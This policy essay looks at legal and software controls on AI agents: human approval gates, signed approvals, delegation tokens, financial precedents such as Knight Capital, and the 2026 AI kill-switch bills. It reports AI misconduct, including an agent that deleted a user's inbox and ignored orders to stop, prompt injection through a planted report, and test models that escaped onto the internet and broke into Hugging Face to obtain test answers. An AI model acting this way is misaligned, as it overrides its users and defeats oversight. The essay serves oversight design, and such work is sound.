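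People who fixed a hidden defect had spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed one. Some of the extra time went into the repair, so the gap overstates how much a longer look would help. More time also doesn't help an approver who can see only outdated information, which may have been the problem in the Minab strike. Fink advises giving people tasks they do well. She argues that they are poor at double-checking an algorithm's accuracy but can listen to the person a decision affects. That suits reviews of loans or benefits better than approvals of valve closures, where there may be no such person for the expert to hear from.

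The case for timely approval requests is partly common sense, since refusing an action after it has happened achieves little. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting, and it did not stop when she told it to. The timing of a warning may matter too. Participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people can lose the alertness a failure produces after a single success. A general reminder at the start of a shift may therefore do little to help approvers catch errors hours later.

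The most promising evidence is for planting errors. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, including any hidden defect they had missed. The catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. The study had no comparison group without this feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain. Participants' confidence hardly changed, which is another reason to measure their performance instead of asking them about it.

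Airports already use this method, inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that their screeners examine. The water agency could add one false request a day to the engineer's 40. Over 25 days, the engineer would see 26 bad requests instead of one. If the engineer's skill stayed the same, about 51% of the engineer's stops would be right, instead of 4%. The extra reviews would take three minutes a day. The software must ensure that a false request never reaches a valve, even if the engineer approves it.

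Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and auditing anyone who approves a long run of requests, but they have not tested either measure. A long run is weak evidence of careless review by itself, because even an excellent approver will produce one when bad requests are rare. An auditor needs to know whether the run contained any bad requests, and planting some ensures that it did.

Planted errors would also give regulators something to enforce. A statute could require operators to plant errors, record how many their approvers catch, and reduce the workload or redesign the gate when the rate falls below a set level. It should also require operators to count the correct actions that approvers block, because otherwise an approver could pass by refusing everything. The regulator would need several months of results, because an engineer who catches 80% of planted errors in the long run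 could easily catch between 16 and 24 out of 25. The operator shouldn't choose all the test cases, since it would have an incentive to plant easy ones.

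## Gates enforced by software

A duty engineer can stop a bad cut-off only if the valve stays open until he or she decides. The water agency's gateway, the enforcement point between the agent and the valve controller, therefore needs to refuse any gated command without a valid approval. American and European regulators have required similar blocks on stock-market orders for years, so there is a record of how they work and fail.

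### One cut-off, from request to log

Suppose at 9 p.m. the agent finds a slow leak in District 7 and proposes to cut off the district from 1 a.m. to 7 a.m. so a crew can repair the leak. The main has not burst, so the emergency exception does not apply, and the six-hour cutoff exceeds the invented rule's four-hour limit.

The agent issues a tool call that lists the valves and the times. The gateway must first identify the program that sent it, so the agent needs its own identity in the agency's systems instead of a borrowed staff account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, recommends a record for each agent that names its operator, the person who authorised it, its tools and the date its authority ends. The review also separates identity from permission. The agent's standing credential proves only which program it is, and the system checks each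 action before permitting it.

The gateway then looks up the agent's scope, meaning what the agency has delegated to it. This agent may change pump speeds within a set range, isolate burst mains and propose longer cut-offs, but it may not touch the pressure alarms.

The trigger is defined by loss of supply, which the gateway cannot determine from a list of valve numbers alone. It therefore runs the list through the agency's model of the network, along with any valves that are already closed, in case this call would complete a cut-off that earlier calls began. The model predicts that District 7 will have no water for six hours. The call meets the trigger and has no approval, so the gateway holds it.

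Next, the gateway sends the engineer an approval request. It should build the request from the agency's own data, including the number of homes and any clinics in the district, and show the agent's reasons separately. Otherwise the engineer might approve the agent's description of the cut-off when the command does something else. The engineer calls the clinic, learns that its tank holds two days' supply, and approves.

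The engineer's device records this decision as a digital signature. Software first computes a fingerprint of the request, including the valves, the times, the agent's identity and a serial number. The fingerprint is a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character of the request. The device signs it with a private key that only the engineer controls, and the gateway verifies the signature with the matching public key. If someone later changes six hours to nine, the signature no longer matches. The serial number lets the gateway refuse a second use of the same approval. A database field marked "approved" offers much less protection because it does not show exactly what the engineer agreed to.

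At 1 a.m. the gateway checks the signature, confirms nobody has withdrawn the approval, and sends the command using a credential the agent never holds. It also schedules the reopening for 7 a.m., so the district gets its water back even if the agent crashes.

Finally, the gateway records the request, the rule it applied, the approval, the command and the valve's reported position in a log that the agent cannot alter. An inspector should start from the valve controller's own history and look for an approval for each long closure. Starting from the approvals would miss the worst breaches, which are cut-offs that nobody approved.

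### Why the check sits outside the agent

*Authorization Architectures* treats language models as unreliable judges of their own authority. In the system it describes, the model proposes an action and a separate component decides whether to allow it. Writing the rule into the agent's instructions would be easier, and a capable model would probably obey it nearly every time, but this would leave the model to judge its own authority.

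One reason is that agents read material their operators do not control. Suppose a contractor's report states that the duty engineer has approved all of tonight's closures. The statement might be a mistake, or someone might have planted it to mislead the agent, which is called prompt injection. Either way, an agent that enforces its own gate might believe it. The review describes prompt injection as a way of bypassing authorisation, because text from a source with no authority directs the use of the agency's powers. A gateway that accepts only a valid signature is unaffected by the report.

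A separate check is also easier to inspect. An auditor can read the gateway's rule and run thousands of sample requests through it, and the rule stays the same when the vendor replaces the language model. The instructions are still worth writing, because an agent given the rule will send the engineer fewer hopeless requests.

However, the gateway depends on its own data. If its map of the network is outdated, it may calculate that a closure affects one street when it affects a whole district. The agency should therefore compare each prediction with the pressure readings that follow, and reopen the valves if the two disagree.

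### Approvals that expire and can be withdrawn

The engineer approved the cut-off at 9.30 p.m., based on the facts at that time. By 1 a.m. the clinic may have used up its tank, or a fire may have started nearby. If the chance of a relevant change is 1% an hour, an approval will rest on outdated facts about 0.5% of the time when used after half an hour, and about 3.5% of the time after three and a half hours. Approvals should therefore expire, and for work planned well ahead the gateway can prompt the engineer to reconfirm shortly before the valve closes. Every extra prompt adds to approval fatigue, so reconfirmation makes sense only for the most serious actions.

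Expiry limits the damage from changes that nobody notices. If the engineer learns of a change, they must be able to revoke the approval, and the gateway must check for revocations at the moment it acts. If the valve has already closed, revocation should start a safe reopening. Revocation cannot undo an irreversible action, such as emptying a reservoir.

The agency also has to be able to revoke the agent's own authority. *Authorization Architectures* lists reasons for doing so that include the end of the task, a leaked credential, an abnormal pattern of calls and a change of prompt or model. The review recommends keeping the records of suspended and retired agents, because investigators may need them. It also warns that an agent the operator approved to read a calendar can do far more once someone connects it to email or payments, even though its code hasn't changed. The review would require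 fresh approval, or a narrower scope, before the agent uses the new tool.

A network fault may stop the gateway from checking whether an approval is still valid. The gateway should then block a planned cut-off, because doing so leaves the district with water. But blocking the isolation of a burst main could flood a street. The agency therefore needs a way for staff to close valves manually in an emergency, and a separate record of those closures. A statute that requires a technical block should specify what happens when the block fails.

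### The delegation envelope

A signature proves that the engineer approved the cut-off, but the cut-off could still be a mistake for other reasons. Armesto and Kolb propose a broader test. They define a delegation envelope as the set of actions that an agent may take on its own:

*D* = { *a* ∈ *A* : σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*) }

Here *A* is the set of actions available to the agent, and ∧ means "and". An action *a* is in the envelope *D* only if it meets four conditions. The semantic condition σ requires the action to match the task. The evidentiary condition ε requires it to rest on acceptable, current sources. The procedural condition π requires a permitted method, and the institutional condition ι requires permission from someone with the authority to give it. The agent must ask about an action at the edge of the envelope, and if an action is outside, it must refer it to a person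 or do nothing.

The table applies the test to a routine pump change and to the District 7 cut-off.

| Condition | Reducing a pump's speed by 5% overnight | Cutting off District 7 for six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The manager asked for lower pressure at night | The manager asked for leaks to be repaired, and the closure affects only the leaking district |
| Evidentiary | Recent pressure readings | Recent readings, a current map and confirmation of the clinic's other source |
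| Procedural | Speed within the set range, alarms on | Safe valve sequence, crew ready, reopening scheduled |
| Institutional | Standing permission from the agency | The duty engineer's signed approval of this cut-off |

The pump change meets all four conditions, so the gateway allows it without human approval. Even if the cut-off meets the first three, it remains outside the envelope until the engineer signs. The signature does not make up for failing another condition. If the engineer approves a closure that the agent planned from last year's map, the evidentiary condition fails, and the gateway should refuse the call even though a check for the signature alone would allow it.

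Software can often only estimate whether a condition holds, for example whether a vague instruction covers a particular repair. Armesto and Kolb therefore require more confidence for more severe actions. Suppose the four conditions are independent and the system is 98% sure of each. It is then about 92% sure that all four hold, which might be enough for a pump change. If the cut-off is 99.9%, the system has to be about 99.975% sure of each.

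A legal gate should exclude the engineer's approval from this calculation because, as in *Giordano*, even an accurate prediction of approval does not count as approval.

The framework also needs a test for whole sequences of actions, such as the small pressure cuts that together leave a district without water, so the gateway has to keep a record of earlier actions. According to *Authorization Architectures*, the two main unsolved problems in the field are limiting the combined effect of many calls and ensuring reliable enforcement while the agent is running.

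Armesto and Kolb offer a conceptual framework and have not tested it on a working system. Using it also takes a lot of preparation, because someone has to write the four conditions for each kind of action. A water agency can do this for valves and pumps, but writing conditions for a general office agent that might do almost anything would be much harder.

### Passing authority to a sub-agent

When the lead agent gives part of the job to a sub-agent, the software controls how much authority the sub-agent receives, although responsibility for the result is a matter of law. Current designs share the principle that authority should narrow at each step of delegation. For example, a sub-agent that works out a valve sequence needs permission to read the network map but not to close any valves.

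Some of the designs in *Authorization Architectures* put the permission in a token, a digital pass that the sub-agent presents when it makes a request. The lead agent can make a weaker pass from its own by adding restrictions, such as "District 7 only" or "until 2 a.m.". The system that receives the pass checks the restrictions on the spot. This suits work that crosses company boundaries, but the receiving system must be able to interpret each restriction, and a revocation may not reach it promptly. A sub-agent with a one-hour pass could keep its authority for up to an hour after the engineer withdrew it, compared with up to five minutes for a five-minute pass.

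Ibrahim and Li (2026) object in *Overlaying Governance* that the contents of such tokens are fixed once issued. They treat delegation as a contract with conditions, such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "only inside the corporate network". Their system stores these contracts in a live graph of who has delegated what to whom, and rechecks the chain of delegation at each request. If the agency cancels the lead agent's authority, the sub-agent's next request should fail too, because its authority depends on the lead agent's. The graph adds to an organisation's existing access rules, so an agent cannot use it to gain access that its user lacks.

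With tokens, an investigator may have to collect logs from several companies to reconstruct one delegation chain. The graph is meant to keep the whole chain in one place for both live checks and later audits.

The graph is the better choice for the agency's own valves, since every command already passes through one gateway and quick revocation matters. Five companies working on one job are unlikely to share a graph, so short-lived tokens may be the best available option there. Ibrahim and Li support their design with formal proofs and speed tests on large synthetic sets of permissions. The speed tests cannot show whether a busy utility would keep its graph up to date.

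### Automatic limits on stock orders

Finance has more experience with such blocks than any other industry that uses automated decisions at scale. Only members can trade directly on a stock exchange, so other investors send their orders through a broker that is a member. By 2010 some American brokers were letting customers send orders under the broker's identity without any checks by the broker, a practice known as "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for these orders but might not know about them until they had been carried out.

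The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American markets regulator, ended the practice with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

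The rule requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject certain orders before they reach the market. These include orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, orders of an abnormal price or size, and apparent duplicates. The price and size checks apply to single orders or to orders over a short period, so they can catch many small orders sent in quick succession as well as one very large order.

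The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer's promise to run its own checks is not enough. A broker may assign some regulatory checks, but not the financial limits, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final client better. The assigning broker must first investigate the customer and put the assignment in a written contract, and it remains responsible for the checks. Every year the broker must review its controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

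An equivalent rule for the water agency would require it to set the gateway's limits itself, whoever built the gateway. Brokers still find this difficult. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, reports in *Market Access Rule* that some firms rely on vendors' tools without understanding how they work, and that some let a trading venue set their limits for them.

Small brokers and trading firms objected that the checks would slow their orders, and one commenter warned that some firms' business models would no longer work. The SEC accepted that the rule might hurt small brokers but gave them no exemption, because a faulty program at a small firm can disrupt the whole market. It estimated that the technology would initially cost each broker $51,000 on average.

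Under the rule, people set the limits in advance and software applies them. The rule does not require a human to approve each order, which would be impossible at 1,000 orders a second. It is therefore a strong precedent for enforcing a legal limit in software, but a weaker one for requiring human approval.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Rule 15c3-5 had been in force for just over a year when Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, had the kind of accident the rule was meant to prevent. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened.

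In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had filled the order. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that made it stop, and never retested Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

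From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9.30, the eighth server began to process customers' orders with the old function, which kept sending more orders because it never detected that it had finished. While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers started running the old function too.

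In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. It lost over $460 million.

Most of Knight's controls were in the wrong place. Its systems checked customers' orders before they reached the faulty servers, and the 212 orders were normal. It had no adequate check on the orders those servers sent out. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. At that morning's average rate, an automatic block at the limit would have stopped trading within about a second.

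Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen. Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened, but the monitoring tool did not show the limits, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the orders continued.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the loss, so the loss was a far stronger reason to install a proper block, yet Knight had not installed one. Its compliance staff had reviewed the controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if the servers malfunctioned. In March 2012 its chief executive signed a certificate that stated only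 that Knight had "processes" to comply, because of a drafting error nobody noticed.

A water agency could easily repeat Knight's mistakes with an AI agent, although Knight's program was not one. The agency might carefully check the instructions that people give the agent but never check the commands that the agent sends. It might leave the agent connected to a tool that nobody has used for years, or write down a limit and assume that some software enforces it. A statute can guard against these mistakes by requiring the agency to test the block with forbidden commands in a safe copy of the system, instead of only certifying that a block exists.

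### Blocks, throttles and overrides in Europe

The EU's equivalent rules are more specific. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to block orders outside set limits on price, value and volume, and to limit the number of messages they send. It also requires a throttle that switches the system off after a trading strategy has run a set number of times, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Knight's fault was endless repetition, which a well-set throttle is suited to stopping.

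RTS 6 also requires "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, describes it as an emergency measure in *Kill functionality* (2017). To use it selectively, a firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Kill functionality cannot reverse a completed trade, so it would have limited Knight's losses only if someone had used it early. Alerts can also come too late. RTS 6 requires them within five seconds of an unexpected event, and Knight made about 7,400 trades in five seconds.

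The override procedure in RTS 6 comes closest to a gate that needs human approval. It lets a firm send an order that its software has blocked, but only in exceptional circumstances, temporarily and for a specific trade. Risk management staff must verify the order and a designated individual must authorise it. This is a better model for the water agency than SB 833's exception, which would have let an employee replace prior approval for a whole system with periodic reviews.

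ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is not binding, distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A trader may continue after a soft block's warning but cannot override a hard block alone. Any change to a hard block's limits should involve risk and compliance staff. When an algorithm splits a large order into pieces, the firm should apply its limits to the original order, each piece and the running total. The limit on the running total is a working example of the limit on combined effects that *Authorization Architectures* finds missing for AI agents.

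The briefing followed a 2024 review, which found that most firms had adopted these controls but their practices varied and were not always robust. ESMA also expects a firm that uses a vendor's algorithm to be able to suspend it without the vendor's consent. It advises firms to consider the risks of trading signals from newer AI, including generative models, when setting limits.

ESMA notes that the EU AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk. Article 14's duty of human oversight therefore does not apply to trading agents, but they are subject to automatic blocks that the Act does not require for high-risk agents in water networks.

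### What carries over from finance

Much of the financial model would work for other agents. The law can make one organisation responsible for the block and forbid that organisation to hand control of it to a vendor. It can require the block to check each action at the last point before it takes effect and to count many small actions together. It can also limit each override to one action and require regular tests. None of this requires the agent to be simple or predictable, because the block checks only the command, not the reasoning behind it.

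The trigger is the hardest part to transfer. Every stock order has a price and a size, so software can compare it with a limit in microseconds, but whether an action is high-stakes often depends on facts that are not in the command. Suppose the agency measured cut-offs by multiplying connections by hours. Cutting off 500 homes for six hours would score 3,000 and cutting off one clinic for three hours would score three, although the clinic cut-off might be far more dangerous.

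The agency can turn some of this context into data for the gateway to check, such as a register of clinics and people on home dialysis, and the fire service's list of current incidents. Someone has to keep the register accurate, and it will not include dangers that nobody foresaw. The invented rule has this weakness too, because its four-hour trigger misses a three-hour cut-off of a clinic. A better rule would require approval for any cut-off, however short, that affects a registered clinic.

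Even a good register may not help with an agent that writes letters. Of two emails of the same length to the same person, one may matter far more because it admits fault in a lawsuit. To tell them apart, the gateway would need to interpret the text, probably with another AI model, and that model would sometimes be wrong. The operator could avoid the problem by letting the agent draft but not send emails to certain recipients, such as opposing lawyers, though this would make more work for staff.

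A broker usually loses only one trade when software wrongly blocks an order, so brokers can set strict limits, but a street may flood if a water agency's gateway wrongly blocks a command to isolate a main. Stopping halfway can also be dangerous. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and the agency would need an equivalent plan for a valve sequence that stops between the third and fourth valves.

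Legislators can make gates easier to enforce by choosing triggers that software can measure, such as a sum of money, the number of people affected, the length of an interruption or the deletion of records. For water cut-offs, a gateway can apply a trigger of "more than four hours, or any registered clinic" at any hour without a person having to interpret it, though this trigger misses some cases that "any cut-off that may endanger health" would cover. The statute can keep the broader wording as a duty on the agency, which would then have to add triggers as it learns of new dangers.

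## Duties to be able to shut an agent down

The gateway only blocks individual commands. If the water agent starts proposing dangerous cut-offs every few minutes, or looks for a way around the gateway, the agency will want to stop the agent itself. Agency staff could cancel the agent's credentials, so the valve controller rejects its commands. The vendor could switch off the control system. The developer of the underlying language model could stop running the model, but this would stop every agent built on it, including those of customers who have had no trouble.

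Operators can already buy tools for cancelling credentials. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account.

A law can require a company to be able to shut an agent down, and it can separately give an official the power to order the shutdown. If the law does only the first, the company decides whether to shut the agent down. Without that requirement, a company that receives an order may be unable to comply, or may be able to comply only by stopping far more than the official asked for. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) criticizes lawmakers for leaving unclear who would trigger a shutdown switch, what it would stop and when that would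 be justified.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act requires

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) contains both a duty and a power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would put the Department of Homeland Security in charge, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. It exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Only a few of the largest developers meet these tests. The water agency would fall outside the bill because it doesn't sell AI.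 Its control-system vendor probably earns too little to be covered.

The revenue test has a gap if a court reads it literally. A model released in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so if each model counts as a separate technology, it would not bring its developer under the bill until January 2027, when the company might be about to replace it. CISA could close the gap when it updates the definitions of covered companies and systems, which it must do within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

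Within the same 90 days, CISA must issue rules requiring a company to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access to it, and shut the system down entirely. The company must also be able to suspend an account, user or pattern of use that it or the department identifies as a risk. CISA must consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its functions or moving customers to an earlier version, and whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the rules don't have to address either.

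The bill does not expressly require a company to test its switch, and CISA would verify a shutdown only after ordering one. An untested switch could fail when needed, as Knight Capital's $2 million limit did because it was not connected. CISA must also publish voluntary shutdown standards, but these are due after 180 days, three months later than the binding rules.

### From an incident to an order

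The department could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
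- A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

An event during structured testing does not count as an incident. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would also decide which incidents the bill covers. But the bill's text gives CISA power only over the definitions of companies and systems, so changing the definition of an incident would apparently take an act of Congress.

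The threshold of ten deaths is high, but the other three kinds of incident don't have to involve harm. If a coding agent edits a settings file it was told to leave alone, it may have altered "operational rules" without permission. The department could then order action against a model with millions of users. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so a court ought to reject a full shutdown over a settings file. But the company would have to obey the order in the meantime.

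A company must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. That is enough time for an investigation but far too long for an emergency, since the department cannot issue an order until it receives the report or learns of the incident some other way.

Before issuing an order, the secretary of homeland security must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The company must then carry out the order, preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its operating data, and tell users as far as is practical. CISA verifies that the company has complied, and the secretary reports to Congress.

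Suppose an order arrives at noon on a Monday. The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the secretary to reconsider, but its petition does not pause the order. If it files at the deadline, the secretary has until the following Monday to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order. It also gives customers no right to petition, so a water agency whose pumps depended on the model would have to rely on the developer to object.

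### Twenty million dollars a day

A company that breaks the ordinary rules could pay up to $2 million a day. The maximum is $20 million a day for breaches of the emergency provisions, including defying an order.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), or about $185 million a day. The higher penalty is about 11% of a day's revenue and the lower one about 1%. Suppose the department ordered a company of this size to switch off a model that brought in 30% of its revenue, or $55 million a day. If the company defied the order, it would keep the $55 million and risk a fine of $20 million.

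But running a model costs a lot of money, and Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, about $6 million a day. A daily fine of $20 million would have more than quadrupled that loss. The fine might come too late, though, because the department must first give the company notice and the chance of a hearing. In an emergency, the department would probably do better to use another part of the bill and refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a federal court to order compliance. Executives who ignore a court order risk being held in contempt.

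The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), which reported that Lieu, newly elected chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in January. If it isn't, he will have to reintroduce it. It is not yet clear what the new Democratic majorities will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). President Trump might also veto such a bill. In September he called the claim that AI will take over the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

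### The breach at Hugging Face

Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, in an isolated environment and with some safeguards deliberately reduced. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. They found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. Congressman Ted Lieu complains in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) that the models roamed the internet unchecked for four days.

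The bill probably would not have applied. GPT-5.6 Sol was a released model, but nobody outside OpenAI could use the prototype. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others. But the bill places that condition in its definition of the company, so the department could argue that a company covered because of its public models must also be able to stop its internal ones. OpenAI could reply that the bill covers a company only in connection with the technology it sells.

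The exclusion for testing is a bigger obstacle. Under the bill, red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) has to take place "in a controlled environment", and OpenAI no longer controlled the environment once its models had reached the internet. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it doesn't define, and OpenAI says the breach occurred during an internal evaluation. The company could also deny that this was a loss of control as the bill defines it, because the models were pursuing a goal it had given them, to solve the test. Nobody at OpenAI wanted them to use the means they did, but the definition mainly concerns goals.

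Excluding tests makes sense because developers deliberately try to provoke models into resisting shutdown or hiding what they are doing, and they would have a reason to test less if they had to report every success. The published draft is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed its role, so the drafters probably did not have this case in mind. A better exclusion would cover only what a model does inside the test environment. Anything it did to someone else's systems would then count as an incident, even during a test.

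Even with that change, an order would have come too late. Hugging Face did not at first know which model was behind the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), so the department would not have known which company to order. Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems when OpenAI's staff got in touch, and OpenAI later deactivated the prototype without an order. A switch inside OpenAI that halted the test as soon as a model left it would have been more useful. That requires a duty that clearly covers internal systems, and monitoring good enough for someone to know when to use the switch.

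The FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development. Because this power covers development, it could apply to a model that nobody outside the company uses. But the secretary could use it only if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the break-in at Hugging Face might not have met that standard.

### A switch that only the company can use

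Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. The company, not the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as a delay. The bill could still go through the ordinary process.

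Paul worried that such an open-ended mandate would cover ordinary software throughout the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into a tool for analysing prescriptions. H.R. 9917 largely avoids this problem with its cost and revenue tests. However, a prescription tool that runs on a covered model will stop working when the developer shuts the model down, even though the law imposes no duty on the doctor.

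Under Kennedy's approach, no official can use the switch to punish a company. The approach also works well when the company wants to stop the model as much as everyone else does, as OpenAI presumably did once it understood what was happening. But it doesn't help when the company thinks its model is safe and the government disagrees, as happened three months earlier.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

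On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model.

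Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone within hours. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The two sides disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, compared the result of the bypass to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that a new filter now blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

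Commerce, which had no statute written for shutting down AI models, used an "is informed" letter. With this export control tool, the department privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for certain exports, effective immediately. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a model remotely is an export at all, because the user sends a question and receives an answer while the model stays on the company's servers. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries but applied to foreign nationals of every country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that such letters do not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments.

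No law required Anthropic to keep a way to shut its models down, but it still withdrew two of them worldwide in an evening. Total shutdown is fairly easy for a developer that runs a model on its own servers, but Anthropic had no way to cut off only some users. The order concerned foreign nationals, and it became a ban on everyone only because the company could not tell which users were foreign nationals. This is less an argument for a single emergency shutdown switch than for the gentler measures that H.R. 9917 only tells CISA to consider.

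H.R. 9917 probably would not have authorised the June order. Tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards is not one of the bill's four kinds of incident unless great harm follows. But the bill would not have prevented the order either, because it leaves the Commerce Department's powers unchanged. If Congress wants shutdown orders to follow one procedure with defined triggers and a right of appeal, it also has to limit how export controls can be used to order shutdowns.

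### Montana's missing duty

H.R. 9917 concerns developers, but an operator needs its own way to take back control. As introduced in 2025, Montana's Senate Bill 212, the Right to Compute Act, would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to keep the ability to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed this duty before passing the act but kept a requirement to have a risk management policy. Official summaries still mention a shutdown requirement, so anyone who relies on them will wrongly think the statute contains one.

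The difference would matter to a water utility in Montana, because a manager can write a risk management policy without learning whether anyone on the night shift can run the pumps by hand. Under the original duty, the utility would have had to find out. California's SB 833 would not have filled this gap, because it mainly concerned approving actions beforehand. The imaginary water agency would benefit more from a duty like Montana's original one than from a switch at the model's developer, because the agency's staff would know sooner that something was wrong and could stop one agent without affecting anyone else's.

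### Whether a shutdown comes too late

Opponents of shutdown laws can point out that a shutdown switch helps only after something has gone wrong. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from a single weekend. The "kill functionality" that EU rules require of trading firms has the same limitation.

A late stop can still prevent most of the harm if the harm builds up over time. If those 17,000 events had been spread evenly over 48 hours, a stop after the first hour would have prevented 98% of them. But the first hour may matter most, because that is when an intruder gets in. An order that needs consultation among three parts of the government won't arrive within an hour, so fast stops have to come from the company, the operator or an automatic monitor. A government order is useful mainly against a company that refuses to act, or in an incident that goes on for days.

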